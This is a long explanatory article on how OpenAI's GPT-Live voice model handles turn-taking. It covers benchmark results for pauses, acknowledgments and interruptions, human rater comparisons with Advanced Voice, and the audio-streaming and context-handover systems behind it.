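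Moshi and PersonaPlex were the only systems that regularly stayed silent at pauses, though Moshi still spoke at 59% of them and PersonaPlex at 72%. They could interrupt much sooner than the others because they did not have to wait for a detector. Moshi was already talking when the pause began in about a quarter of its interruptions, and PersonaPlex in about three in ten.

The scoring counted any word during a pause as taking the floor, so a spoken acknowledgment could count against a system. When people rechecked 20 of the pauses, they heard an acknowledgment from the real listener in seven. Moving the measured end of each pause by a quarter of a second could also change which system interrupted most, although GPT-Realtime still almost never stayed silent.

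Moshi's 29% is far below its 98% on Full-Duplex-Bench. The tests used different recordings and methods, but the conversation history may also have mattered. Bastani and Modarressi gave the full-duplex models up to 164 seconds of earlier conversation, with the real listener's speech in the model's own stream, so Moshi was continuing from a human listener's behavior as if it were its own.

GPT-Realtime had an advantage at turn ends because the test signaled when the turn was over. Its median response time of about half a second therefore leaves out the time its detector would normally wait to decide that the speaker had finished. PersonaPlex had to recognize the end from the audio and took 1.1 seconds. Moshi's median was only 86 milliseconds because it was often already speaking when the turn ended, and it said nothing at 19% of turn ends.

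In the same study, GPT-Realtime correctly answered about 97% of simple general-knowledge questions, compared with 33% for Moshi and 23% for PersonaPlex. The two research models are much less capable than a commercial assistant, so their results cannot predict GPT-Live's.

### Asking a model to wait or interrupt

People sometimes want an assistant to change when it speaks. Someone practicing a speech may want it to stay quiet until the end, and a student may want it to point out a mistake immediately. In *INSTRUCT-FD*, published in July 2026, Tang, Ma and colleagues tested whether six voice systems could follow such requests. They did not test GPT-Live, and they left out GPT-Realtime because they considered its way of handling interruptions unsuitable for the test.

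The benchmark has 912 cases built from artificial conversations. A language model grades whether the system followed its instruction, using a transcript that gives the time of every word. The model's grades matched human judgments in 89% of 180 sampled cases. The table compares three of the systems with people who listened to the same kinds of cases and chose what the assistant should do.

| Instruction | Gemini Live | PersonaPlex | Moshi | People |
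|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent until the user has finished | 72.4% | 66.7% | 12.8% | 93.2% |
| Give acknowledgments at certain moments | 50.0% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 63.7% |
| Interrupt when a certain thing happens | 5.8% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 81.2% |
| Keep talking when the user says "mhmm" | 71.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Respond at once when the user interrupts | 86.3% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 98.3% |
| All cases | 64.4% | 47.0% | 21.1% | 89.6% |

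Moshi usually kept talking when the user murmured agreement, but it also rarely responded properly to real interruptions. Its 88.3% therefore reflects a tendency to keep talking more than an ability to tell agreement from interruption.

To measure the effect of the instructions, Tang and colleagues ran the same cases without them. PersonaPlex's score for staying silent fell by only 5.8 percentage points and Moshi's by 1.9, differences small enough to be due to chance. Both models mostly behaved the same with or without the instructions. For people, the instruction to stay silent made a difference of 38.6 points. Gemini changed most in giving acknowledgments, where the instruction added 42.5 points.

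Moshi's result is less surprising because its developers had not designed it to take written instructions about its role. PersonaPlex accepts such instructions, but it was trained to play characters and use facts from its role description, which is different from learning when to speak.

Some everyday situations were especially difficult for the systems. When the user dictated a phone number or an address in parts, Gemini waited as instructed in 33% of cases, PersonaPlex in 13% and Moshi in 8%. When the user mentioned a dangerous false belief that the assistant was supposed to correct immediately, Moshi did so correctly in 4% of cases, and Gemini and PersonaPlex never did. The systems often said the right thing at the wrong time, such as "I see" only after the user had finished.

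### Possible, but not guaranteed

Moshi and PersonaPlex have the same basic design, yet one stayed silent on request five times as often as the other. The difference must come largely from PersonaPlex's later training. Full-duplex design makes good timing possible because the model can listen, speak or stay silent at any moment, but it has to be trained to choose the right one. OpenAI describes GPT-Live as full-duplex, so good timing is possible in principle, but only tests of GPT-Live can show how good its timing is.

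A system can also behave well with a different design. The version of Gemini that scored highest in INSTRUCT-FD used a detector on Google's servers, according to the settings Tang and colleagues list. Negi and colleagues also conclude in their survey that a system's architecture does not determine its results. They point to DuplexCascade, a chain of separate models that divides speech into very short "micro-turns" instead of waiting for a complete turn.

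A model's turn-taking also depends on the other speaker. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had three full-duplex models, including PersonaPlex, talk to each other in 7,560 one-minute conversations. The model itself explained 74% of the variation between pairings in how often it cut into pauses, but its partner explained 65% of the variation in whether it took its turn when the partner finished speaking. These conversations were between machines, but they suggest that a test with recorded speech can show how often a model interrupts pauses more reliably than how smoothly it will exchange turns with a particular person.

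## July 2026: the behaviors GPT-Live shipped with

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI made a full-duplex model the default in ChatGPT Voice. Go, Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-Live-1, and free users got the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. Both worked in the iPhone and Android apps and on the ChatGPT website, but OpenAI left out Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces at first. Voice usually costs more to run than text, but according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, OpenAI said those costs had fallen far enough to include free users from the first day.

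People could still choose the older modes, Advanced and Standard, in the voice settings. Anyone who used live video or screen sharing had a reason to stay with Advanced, because GPT-Live supported neither. OpenAI said at launch that it was working to add both soon. Live still lacked them when OpenAI said on its help page that it would retire Advanced and Standard on 11 December 2026 and switch their remaining users to Live.

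On 9 September OpenAI moved Go subscribers to the smaller model, and on 15 October it introduced GPT-Live-1.1 and its mini version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. The October models had more natural accents and more varied phrases for telling the user that a search was under way. OpenAI announced no change to their turn-taking.

### Many decisions per second

OpenAI attributes most of the new behaviors to GPT-Live's ability to process incoming audio continuously while it produces its own. This lets it decide "many times per second" whether to speak, continue listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* adds that the company removed the turn detector from the audio path. The model can therefore start responding without waiting for a separate component to detect the end of the user's turn.

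GPT-Live differs from Advanced Voice mainly in the information behind each decision and the ability to revise it. Advanced Voice's silence detector also checks for sound many times per second, because it has to time each silence. But it relies only on sound, or at best on sound and a rough estimate of whether the sentence is finished, and once it detects a long enough silence, the reply begins. GPT-Live's model also has access to the words, the tone and the conversation so far, and it can revise a decision a fraction of a second later.

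How the restaurant request would go depends on how often the model decides, and OpenAI has given no number. Moshi chooses 12.5 times per second. Assuming a round ten for GPT-Live, a good run would look like this:

1. **"Book a table for"**: The model keeps listening.
2. **The 0.9-second pause**: It chooses to keep listening nine times in a row. A single choice to speak would produce "For how many?" just as the user goes on.
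3. **"Six people"**: The request could be complete here. The model has to allow a little more time, or it will talk over "near the station".
4. **"Near the station"**: The model speaks and uses a tool. It says something like "Sure, let me look" while the search starts.
5. **"Okay", murmured during the list of restaurants**: It keeps speaking.
6. **"No, make it seven"**: It pauses its own speech, listens, and then starts a new search for seven people.

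OpenAI lists interrupting among the model's choices but gives no example of when GPT-Live should do it. The model might, for instance, break in to ask which day is right if a user requests a table for "Friday the 14th" in a month when the 14th is a Thursday. Speaking over the user is also useful in live translation, which OpenAI says the design makes possible.

OpenAI's statement does not define "pause", but it most naturally means that the model stops speaking. OpenAI's list also leaves out acknowledging the user. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, lists this as a separate action, but an "mhmm" could equally count as very brief speech, as it does in Moshi.

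It's unclear whether GPT-Live chooses from a list. OpenAI's statement is consistent with both a model like Moshi, which listens by generating near-silence, and one that outputs an explicit command before each piece of audio.

The same article notes that OpenAI left out the models' size, architectural details, training data and latency measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety testing, does name broad categories of training data: public internet material, partner material, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It does not say whether the data included recordings of two people talking on separate channels. This is a serious gap for understanding turn-taking, because Moshi and PersonaPlex share a design but time their speech very differently after different training.

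### Saying "mhmm" while the user talks

When a user tells a long story, GPT-Live may say "mhmm", "yeah" or "got it" and then go quiet while the user keeps talking. Advanced Voice could not do this because it spoke only after the user's turn had ended, so an "mhmm" would have been its whole reply and the user would have had to start speaking again.

According to OpenAI, these sounds let users know that ChatGPT is following along. They are weaker evidence of understanding than the same sounds from a person, because a model can learn where listeners usually say "mhmm" and produce one there without understanding much of what the user said. The user finds out how much it understood only from its next full reply.

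The choice of words can also affect whether the user keeps talking. A listener can say "mhmm" without committing to much, but "got it" suggests that the speaker has said enough. If GPT-Live says "got it" after "Book a table for six people", the user may stop without adding "near the station".

Being able to speak during the user's turn does not guarantee good timing. In tests by Tang and colleagues, PersonaPlex and Moshi rarely gave acknowledgments as instructed, even though both can talk and listen at once. OpenAI has not reported how often GPT-Live acknowledges the user, how many of those sounds come at an awkward moment, or how many grow into a reply that takes over the user's turn. The voice settings on OpenAI's help page do not include a switch for acknowledgments, but users can ask for a different response style during a conversation, which might also work for acknowledgments.

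In October, OpenAI varied the phrases GPT-Live uses to say that it is looking something up. These phrases fill a silence in the assistant's own turn, after the user has finished speaking and is waiting for an answer.

### Stopping when the user interrupts

OpenAI had promoted this ability two years earlier. Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024) reported from the first demonstration of GPT-4o that the assistant could change direction when people talked over it. OpenAI later offered similar technology to developers, and its *Introducing the Realtime API* described the automatic handling of interruptions as "much like Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT". Every deliberate interruption succeeded in Agora's tests, which supports these accounts.

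When a ChatGPT user breaks in with a question, the reply stops and ChatGPT turns to the question, roughly as it did before GPT-Live, but the mechanism has changed. With a turn-based model, a detector halts the reply when it registers speech, whatever the speech is. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) attributes GPT-Live's handling of interruptions to one model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together.

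GPT-Live's design suggests that it could continue a list when a user murmurs "okay" and stop when the user says "no, make it seven." In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised that users could interrupt GPT-Live, but not that it would keep talking when they only murmured agreement. For many people, keeping talking would be the bigger improvement, since Advanced Voice already stopped readily, often when it shouldn't have.

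The model has to hear at least part of a word before it can tell whether the user wants to take a turn, and it talks over the user during that time. People usually keep talking for a moment after someone interrupts them, so a model can take a moment to decide before it seems rude. OpenAI gave no figure at launch for how quickly GPT-Live stops talking, and it didn't say whether the phone app also cuts the sound by itself as soon as it detects a voice. Doing that would make interruptions feel faster, but it would bring back the unwanted stops.

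OpenAI says that after an interruption, ChatGPT should follow the latest part of the conversation, which in the restaurant example means a table for seven. OpenAI adds that overlapping speech, noise, the network and microphone settings can all affect what the model picks up, and an interruption nearly always involves overlapping speech.

### Waiting while the user thinks

Users' most persistent complaint had been about being cut off. OpenAI says that if someone takes a moment to think, ChatGPT Voice "now waits instead of jumping in and interrupting". Advanced Voice had replied whenever a pause outlasted the detector's silence limit.

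A full-duplex system still has to guess whether a pause is the end of a turn, although *The Batch* concludes that the design makes this guess "redundant". When GPT-Live stays silent after "Book a table for", it is predicting that the user will continue. That prediction now comes from a large model with far more information than a small detector had, which should make it more accurate. But Moshi has no separate detector either, and it still interrupted many pauses.

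Longer pauses are probably harder for GPT-Live because, as with Moshi, small risks add up. If it decides whether to speak ten times per second, with a 0.1% chance of speaking each time, the risk of an interruption is about 0.9% over the pause in the restaurant request and about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) over a 30-second pause. The real chances would vary with the conversation, and some users would welcome a "Take your time" after half a minute of silence. Still, the calculation is consistent with OpenAI's help page, which lists long pauses among the causes of interruptions that "can still happen".

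OpenAI does not say how long a long pause is, or whether the model has an upper limit. It has documented one limit outside the model. Since August 2026, if a voice conversation running in the background on a phone no longer seems active, ChatGPT may check whether the user is still there and end the session if nobody answers. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, and users who don't want it can turn off background conversations.

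### Staying quiet on request

OpenAI says ChatGPT Voice will stay quiet and listen if a user asks it to. Someone rehearsing a wedding speech, for example, needs this as well as patience with pauses, because they will finish many sentences that would normally invite a reply and want none until they ask for it. On its help page, OpenAI suggests giving the instruction at the start of the conversation, in words such as "Wait until I ask you to respond."

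Advanced Voice tended to agree to such requests and then interrupt anyway, apparently because the detector's timer kept running.

GPT-Live no longer has that obstacle, because the same model processes the instruction and controls when to speak. OpenAI has not explained this behavior, but this explanation follows from the design the company describes. The design allows GPT-Live to follow the instruction but does not guarantee that it will. PersonaPlex, which is also full-duplex, barely changed its behavior when Tang and colleagues told it to stay silent. A full-duplex model has to learn to stay quiet because of an instruction it heard ten minutes earlier, and OpenAI has not said how, or whether, it trained GPT-Live to do this.

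OpenAI is also more cautious on the help page than in the launch announcement, warning that long pauses, background speech or other sounds may still make Live respond after a user asks it to wait. Long pauses are hard to avoid when rehearsing a speech. The button in Standard Voice was cruder but more dependable, because the turn lasted as long as the user held it down.

It's also unclear whether "quiet" means complete silence. The suggested wording is an instruction not to respond, which could reasonably allow an occasional "mhmm". Some speakers would like the encouragement. Others, including anyone recording the rehearsal, would have to ask for complete silence, and might still not get it.

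### Slowing down

Slowing down on request has little to do with turn-taking, although Engadget put it in the headline of its launch report. It affects how ChatGPT speaks, while the other behaviors concern when it speaks. A strictly turn-based system can do this just as well, starting with its next reply.

A single request can involve both turn-taking and following instructions. If the user says "slower, please" while ChatGPT is quickly listing restaurants, it first has to stop talking, which is a turn-taking decision, and then continue more slowly, which is following an instruction. A language learner may want both slow speech and plenty of time to answer, and a model could grant one request and ignore the other.

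Advanced Voice could already change its pace, at least sometimes. In Beebom's hands-on test, *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, it counted quickly and sped up further when told "faster". Slowing down seems to have been less reliable. In the OpenAI forum thread *Advanced Voice Mode.- Slow down the speech!*, a language learner tried asking directly and adding the request to the app's personalization settings, but neither worked. Another person could sometimes get the voice to speak in a more comfortable way, but the change did not last. These are only a few people's experiences, but they suggest that GPT-Live improved on something Advanced Voice did unevenly, or perhaps that OpenAI just advertised the ability more prominently.

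Standard Voice was at a disadvantage here because one model wrote the reply and another read it aloud. A request to slow down went to the first model, which could change the text but had no documented control over the speed of the voice. In another forum thread, *ChatGPT app*, one person suggested putting ellipses between all the words to signal slow speech. Another complained that ChatGPT sped up only slightly and briefly when asked. That person wanted faster speech while working with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which got the new voice feature in July 2026, so the complaint may well be about GPT-Live.

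Users can ask for faster or slower speech but can't set an exact speed, according to both the reply in the thread and OpenAI's help page. OpenAI has not said how far GPT-Live can slow down or how long it keeps to the new pace. In the system card, OpenAI lists "changes in pace" with pauses and interruptions as things the models can follow. This seems to mean changes in the *user's* pace, which affect turn-taking because a person who speaks slowly also tends to leave longer silences, and a listener who has noticed this will wait longer before answering.

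### Following the user's voice through noise

GPT-Live is also supposed to cope better with passing traffic and nearby conversations, which cause different problems. Traffic noise contains no words, but it could cause errors in Advanced Voice's silence detector. Removing the detector should fix this, although loud traffic can still drown out the user.

A conversation at the next table is harder to handle, because it is speech and may sound like a request. In Agora's tests, background voices often made Advanced Voice stop mid-reply. To ignore them, a system has to work out which voice is the user's, perhaps from its volume, its sound or the topic. A full-duplex model has this problem all the time, because the microphone stays open while it speaks.

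OpenAI says that ChatGPT is "better at focusing on your voice" but does not explain how. The app could filter the sound before it reaches the model, the model could have learned from noisy recordings to follow the main speaker, or OpenAI may have combined the two. Kyutai took the second approach with Moshi, adding noise to some of its training audio. OpenAI still recommends headphones, a quieter room or the iPhone's Voice Isolation setting, which it also recommended for Advanced Voice, to people who have trouble. It warns that Live is meant mainly for one-on-one conversation and may answer when people are talking to each other.

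### How people rated GPT-Live against Advanced Voice

OpenAI's main evidence at launch for better conversation was a set of comparisons by human raters. They took part in "matched" conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, presumably meaning that conversations with the two systems were similar in length and purpose. The comparisons covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural the interaction felt.

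OpenAI wrote in its announcement that raters "strongly preferred" both new models to Advanced Voice. According to *The Batch*, OpenAI's launch charts show that 75.7% preferred GPT-Live-1 and 69.2% preferred GPT-Live-1 mini. Indriawan (2026), in *GPT-Live review*, gives the same percentages along with average scores out of seven. The review appeared on the blog of eesel, a company that sells AI for customer service, and the scores are best taken as a secondhand copy of OpenAI's chart.

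| Model | Preferred to Advanced Voice | Flow, out of 7 | Pleasantness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 75.7% | 4.96 | 5.19 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 69.2% | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Advanced Voice | (50% would be a tie) | 3.80 | 3.82 |

Assuming no ties, raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older Advanced Voice in about three out of four comparisons. Their average rating for flow rose by 1.16 points, to just under five out of seven.

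The scores do not show how much of the preference came from turn-taking. GPT-Live-1 gained more in pleasantness (1.37 points) than in flow. OpenAI had remastered the nine ChatGPT voices for it, and it could pass difficult questions to a stronger model, so people may have liked the sound or the answers as well as the timing. A test of turn-taking alone would have to vary the timing of the system's speech while keeping the voice and answer quality the same.

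OpenAI's announcement also leaves out the number of raters and conversations, which makes the result hard to judge. With 100 comparisons, 75.7% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000, it would be less than 3. GPT-Live-1 would beat Advanced Voice in both cases. The 6.5-point gap between GPT-Live-1 and the mini version could easily be chance with 100 comparisons for each model, but probably not with 1,000. These margins assume that every comparison was independent, which would not be true if a few raters each did many of them.

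OpenAI did not describe the raters, their languages or their devices, or say whether any conversations took place in noisy rooms, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to everyday use. Even if the systems' names were hidden, raters could have recognized GPT-Live from an "mhmm" in the middle of a sentence. The raters considered turn-taking and interruptions, but OpenAI published no separate scores for either, or for acknowledgments, pauses or requests to stay quiet. It compared GPT-Live only with its own earlier mode, as *The Batch* points out, and not with rivals such as Gemini Live.

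### The three modes side by side

The GPT-Live column gives what OpenAI says the models do. The entries for the older modes also draw on Agora's measurements and users' reports.

| Behavior | Standard Voice | Advanced Voice | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user mid-turn | No; it could speak only after the turn ended | No, for the same reason | Yes, with "mhmm", "yeah" or "got it" |
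| Stops when interrupted | Yes, in all of Agora's trials | Yes, in all of Agora's trials, after about 0.9 seconds | Yes; one model processes the user's speech and its own |
| Waits through a pause | Until the detector ended the turn, or for as long as the user held the button | Until the detector ended the turn; OpenAI tried to reduce interruptions in March 2025 | Yes, but a long pause may still trigger a reply |
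| Stays quiet when told to | Yes, if the user held the button | Agreed, then interrupted, in users' informal trials | Yes, but pauses and other sounds may still trigger a reply |
| Slows down on request | No documented control over the voice's speed | Could change pace, but users reported failures and short-lived changes | Yes, without an exact speed setting |
| Follows the user through noise | Background speech stopped it in 30 of 30 trials | Background speech stopped it in 20 of 30 trials | Better than before, with no figure given; works best with one speaker |

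## August 2026: how the system keeps audio flowing

A voice model can start speaking at the right moment and still sound late to the user, because its audio has to cross several servers and a network first. On 3 August 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-Live's launch, Uberti and Malkani described the system OpenAI had built in six months to carry this audio.

Removing the turn detector imposed stricter timing requirements on the rest of the system. A turn-based model could handle speech that arrived unevenly, but GPT-Live has to receive and send every audio frame on schedule.

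Uberti thought no detector could be accurate enough. In an interview summarized in BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built*, Uberti compared relying on one to "asking a child to make decisions for an adult" and said that even 95% accuracy (about one mistake in every 20 turns) would be too low.

### From the microphone to the model and back

Zhang and McDonald (2026), in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*, describe the network part of the route. OpenAI built it before GPT-Live and then extended it so that audio streams all the way to the model. One frame of "near the station" makes this trip:

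1. The phone records a slice of sound, compresses and encrypts it, and sends it in a packet.
2. A relay near the user forwards the packet, still encrypted, to the server responsible for the conversation.
3. That server, called a transceiver, decrypts the audio and passes it toward the voice model.
4. The model processes it while producing audio of its own.
5. The model's audio goes back through the transceiver and the relay.
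6. The phone holds the packet in a small buffer until it is time to play it.

OpenAI uses WebRTC, an open standard for live audio and video. Each WebRTC packet holds 20 milliseconds of sound by default, according to *How WebRTC's NetEQ Jitter Buffer Provides Smooth Audio* (Lyu, 2025). OpenAI has not published GPT-Live's setting.

The last step has a strict deadline. As WebRTC's *NetEq* explains, the playback software takes 10 milliseconds of sound from the buffer at a time. If the next packet is missing, the software fills the gap by extending the sound it has just played, and if the packet arrives too late, the software discards it. The software can also slow playback slightly when the buffer runs low and speed it up afterwards. These methods hide small delays. But if the buffer holds 60 milliseconds of sound and the next packet is 100 milliseconds late, the software has to generate the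 missing 40 milliseconds and the user may hear a glitch, while a longer delay causes a pause.

A larger buffer would hide longer delays, but it would also play every word later. A film streaming service can store minutes of sound in advance, but Lyu puts the limit for a call at a few hundred milliseconds, because conversation becomes difficult once the total delay exceeds about half a second.

An accidental pause can also change who speaks next. If GPT-Live's audio stalls after "There's a table at seven", the user may think the turn is over and start answering, even though the model has already produced the rest of the sentence.

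Delays in the other direction, from the user to GPT-Live, affect the model. If "no, make it seven" arrives late, GPT-Live keeps talking for longer. Agora points out that a network delay can also look like a hesitating user. Silence has to arrive on time too. OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live*, a guide to the version that OpenAI later released to developers, calls for a continuous microphone stream, sent at the speed it is recorded. The instructions for greeting a caller in OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* include sending the silence before the caller speaks.

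### A separate path for audio

OpenAI's engineers worked from the principle that "the voice must flow", Uberti said in InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026). Only audio handling and the voice model run on the live path. Searches, other tools and saving the conversation run elsewhere, and the live path does not wait for them. If a restaurant search takes eight seconds, GPT-Live can still respond when the user adds "somewhere quiet" in the meantime. OpenAI's *Connect a browser to GPT-Live* shows developers the same division, with sound on media tracks and transcripts and delegated work on a separate data channel.

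OpenAI also had to rethink how voice data reaches its safety systems. According to OpenAI's system card, these systems check the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt a reply. GPT-Live may therefore stop mid-sentence because of a safety check rather than a turn-taking decision.

The engineers replaced Python with Go in the software that handles the audio. In the BlogGeek.me interview, Uberti explained that Python could not keep to the 10-millisecond accuracy that live audio needs. Uberti and Malkani report that frames now arrive much more smoothly, with the new system's p95 matching the old system's p50. This means 95% of frames now reach a level of smoothness that only half reached before.

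If half of the old system's frames arrived within 15 milliseconds of schedule, 95% of the new system's frames would. At 50 frames per second, the number outside that range would fall from 25 per second to two or three.

Uberti and Malkani do not give the actual values or say how late the slowest 5% of frames are. A few very late frames can disrupt a sentence even if the rest arrive on time. The figure also appears to describe OpenAI's own software, which cannot fix a poor mobile connection.

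OpenAI also reduced the time it takes to start a conversation, because the user's first words can be lost if connecting is slow. Uberti and Malkani say that a new protocol called WARP cuts the network round trips needed to start from six to one. According to the draft specification at the IETF, an internet standards body, WARP cuts them to two. BlogGeek.me says that another technique, Instant Connect, removes the second round trip.

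### Moving a conversation to a fresh copy of the model

Long conversations create another risk of silence. GPT-Live's context, the record of the conversation it works from, keeps growing and can exceed the model's limit. OpenAI also starts and shuts down copies of the model as demand changes, so a copy may have to shut down while someone is still talking to it.

In both cases, OpenAI moves the conversation without stopping it. The system starts a second copy, loads it with the conversation so far, and runs both copies in parallel. When the new one is ready, it takes over.

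If the context is nearly full, the system must also shorten it, a step Uberti and Malkani call compaction. A model stores intermediate results for everything it has processed, and changing the earlier conversation makes those results useless. The new copy of GPT-Live therefore has to process the shortened context from the beginning. This takes time, and the old copy keeps talking in the meantime.

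According to OpenAI, the developer version's context holds 128,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text and sound. When the context is more than 90% full, or about 115,000 tokens, the system starts a replacement copy. The new copy receives the developer's original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. ChatGPT's limits may be different.

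The user may notice a change in behavior even without hearing a break. If they said "Wait until I ask you to respond" an hour earlier, that request carries over only if the summary includes it, because spoken requests are treated as ordinary history and aren't protected like the developer's instructions. The earlier audio may also have shown how long this person tends to pause. OpenAI has not reported whether GPT-Live interrupts more often after switching to a new copy, and Uberti and Malkani do not explain how the new copy finishes a sentence the old one began.

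### Talking while another model works

After the user asks for a table near the station, it is GPT-Live's turn to speak, but it may not have an answer yet. It delegates the search to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch). Meanwhile, it can say "let me look", ask "Indoors or outside?", or stay quiet. If the result arrives while the user is talking, GPT-Live has to find a suitable moment to mention it.

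Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can briefly keep the conversation going, but "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They focused on how soon the stronger model produces something useful for the conversation, even if that model still has more work to do.

Much of the time saved comes from preparing the stronger model in advance. When a voice conversation starts, OpenAI's server also opens a session with that model, sets up its tools and has it process the initial context, so the first request doesn't have to wait for this work. The session stays open, and later requests go to the same place, where the system can reuse earlier processing. The engineers also adjusted how much the model reasons, how long its output can be and how many rounds of tool calls it makes. They published no before-and-after times, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

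A rule outside the voice model may trigger some of the phrases that fill the wait. In the developer version, a company can run its own background model. According to OpenAI's delegation guide, the system then automatically requests a spoken acknowledgment when GPT-Live delegates a task. The company can delay that request (by 800 milliseconds in OpenAI's example) and cancel it with a silent update, but GPT-Live may still speak on its own. The company can also send each result either to be spoken aloud or as background for later replies. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT handles acknowledgments this way.

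Interrupting GPT-Live stops its speech but not the background work. If the user says "no, make it seven" during a search for a table for six, the search continues unless the application cancels it. The application also has to discard the outdated result, or GPT-Live could still offer a table for six.

When a company runs its own background model, GPT-Live signals that it is handing over a task but doesn't specify the task, according to the documentation for Pipecat, a framework for building voice assistants. The background model has to work out the request from a transcript, which may contain mistakes.

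### Turning overlapping speech into messages

GPT-Live's audio has no marked turns, but ChatGPT's screen and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems need separate messages from the user and the assistant. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is.

The newest message is provisional, so its words, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. Once one speaker has kept the turn long enough, the server makes the message final. ChatGPT shows the provisional version on screen and can correct it later, while the analytics system waits for the final one.

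A turn detector has a similar tradeoff. If the server commits too early, it splits one thought into several messages, and if it waits too long, the text appears late. But neither mistake makes GPT-Live start or stop speaking, because the live audio does not depend on these messages.

The restaurant conversation might produce these messages under the rules that Uberti and Malkani describe:

| What happens aloud | Likely messages |
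|---|---|
| The user says "Book a table for six people", GPT-Live says "mm hmm", and the user adds "near the station" | One user message with the whole request |
| GPT-Live breaks in with "The 14th is a Thursday" while the user is talking | A separate assistant message |
| The user murmurs "okay" while GPT-Live lists restaurants | One assistant message with the whole list; the "okay" may appear before or after it |

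The "mm hmm" doesn't need to become a message because it isn't a speaking turn. Showing it separately could split the user's request in two.

ChatGPT's transcript can therefore differ from the conversation even when every word in it is correct. It may leave out acknowledgments, and it shows overlapping speech as if people had spoken one after another. GPT-Live's audio can also include laughter that the model does not transcribe, according to LiveKit, a company that makes tools for voice applications. A transcript is thus poor evidence of whether GPT-Live interrupted someone or said "mhmm" at a good moment. A recording with each speaker on a separate track is much better evidence.

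Other applications may divide the same speech into turns differently. OpenAI sends developers fragments of text with approximate times and no marker for the end of a turn. It suggests showing an assistant's "Sure" as a separate message while continuing to add text to the caller's message. LiveKit's software treats GPT-Live's speech as one turn if the pauses in that speech are shorter than about half a second.

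GPT-Live's record of the conversation can also be wrong. If an application cuts off the sound when it detects the user's voice, the model's context still contains the whole reply. LiveKit notes that developers can remove the unheard part with OpenAI's turn-based models, but not with GPT-Live.

### A silent test on live conversations

Before launch, OpenAI tested GPT-Live by sending a small but growing share of real ChatGPT Voice sessions to both Advanced Voice and GPT-Live. Users heard only Advanced Voice's replies, and the system discarded GPT-Live's output. Uberti told InfoQ that GPT-Live's side of the test had no user credentials and was effectively read-only.

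Real traffic slowed the system in ways that tests with artificial speech had not predicted. The engineers learned that capacity depended on more than the speed of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Voice sessions stay open and send frames continuously, so they also use ordinary processors, queues and network connections. One supporting component reached its limit early, so requests piled up and delays grew. The engineers then began to ask how many conversations the system could sustain at once with every frame on schedule.

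In some regions, the GPUs were also in a different place from the ordinary processors that fed them, which added delay. Other faults appeared only over whole conversations. Long sessions strained memory, the system had to restore conversations after reconnections, and users who hung up exposed errors in how sessions closed. Overall figures on some of OpenAI's dashboards had also hidden individual failing servers.

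The test was much less suited to judging GPT-Live's turn-taking, because the users were responding to Advanced Voice. They never heard GPT-Live's "mhmm", so the test could not show whether it would encourage or annoy them. If a user stopped talking because Advanced Voice had cut in, GPT-Live received a silence it had not caused. OpenAI could still have counted how often GPT-Live spoke during users' pauses, but it has not published a figure.

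### How GPT-Live learned when to speak

Delivering audio quickly and steadily does not ensure that the model speaks at the right moments. Uberti and Malkani do not explain how OpenAI trained the model to choose those moments. It may have learned from recorded calls (as Moshi partly did), artificial dialogue, people's ratings of its timing, or some combination of these. They also do not say how long each of the model's frames lasts.

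The training is especially important because developers cannot correct the model's timing with a separate turn detector. LiveKit offers turn-detection settings for other models, but they have no effect on when GPT-Live stops talking. A developer can give GPT-Live instructions or stop playing its audio, but if playback stops, the model keeps generating speech until it stops by itself.

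## September 2026: OpenAI's benchmark results and the release to developers

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers, who could build it into their own apps and phone lines. OpenAI also published test results, including a gain of 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench over GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of its turn-based models for developers.

### Version 1: pauses, acknowledgments, turn ends and interruptions

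A group led by Guan-Ting Lin of National Taiwan University created Full-Duplex-Bench. The benchmark's software plays prepared speech to a voice system and records what the system does. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that FD-Bench is an unrelated series of tests.

Version 1 has 727 clips, going by the counts in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026). Its main score is the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the system takes the floor. A high rate is good after a turn end or an interruption, and bad during a pause or a long story. Kim (2026), in *DiffuPlex*, ran Moshi and PersonaPlex through all of it:

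| Moment | Clips | What the system should do | Moshi took the floor | PersonaPlex took the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, recorded conversation | 216 | Leave the floor to the user | 100% | 34.3% |
| Pause, synthetic speech | 137 | Leave the floor to the user | 99.3% | 30.7% |
| Long stretch of user speech | 55 | Give a brief acknowledgment at most | 58.2% | 20.0% |
| End of the user's turn | 119 | Take the floor | 100% | 94.1% |
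| Interruption by the user | 200 | Take the floor and answer | 76.5% | 93.0% |

A system that never made a sound would get a perfect takeover rate on the first three rows, which contain more than half of the clips. For acknowledgments, the benchmark therefore also measures how often the system gives them and how closely their timing matches that of human listeners. PersonaPlex took over less often than Moshi in those clips, but it gave an acknowledgment only about every 17 seconds, while Moshi gave one every five or six.

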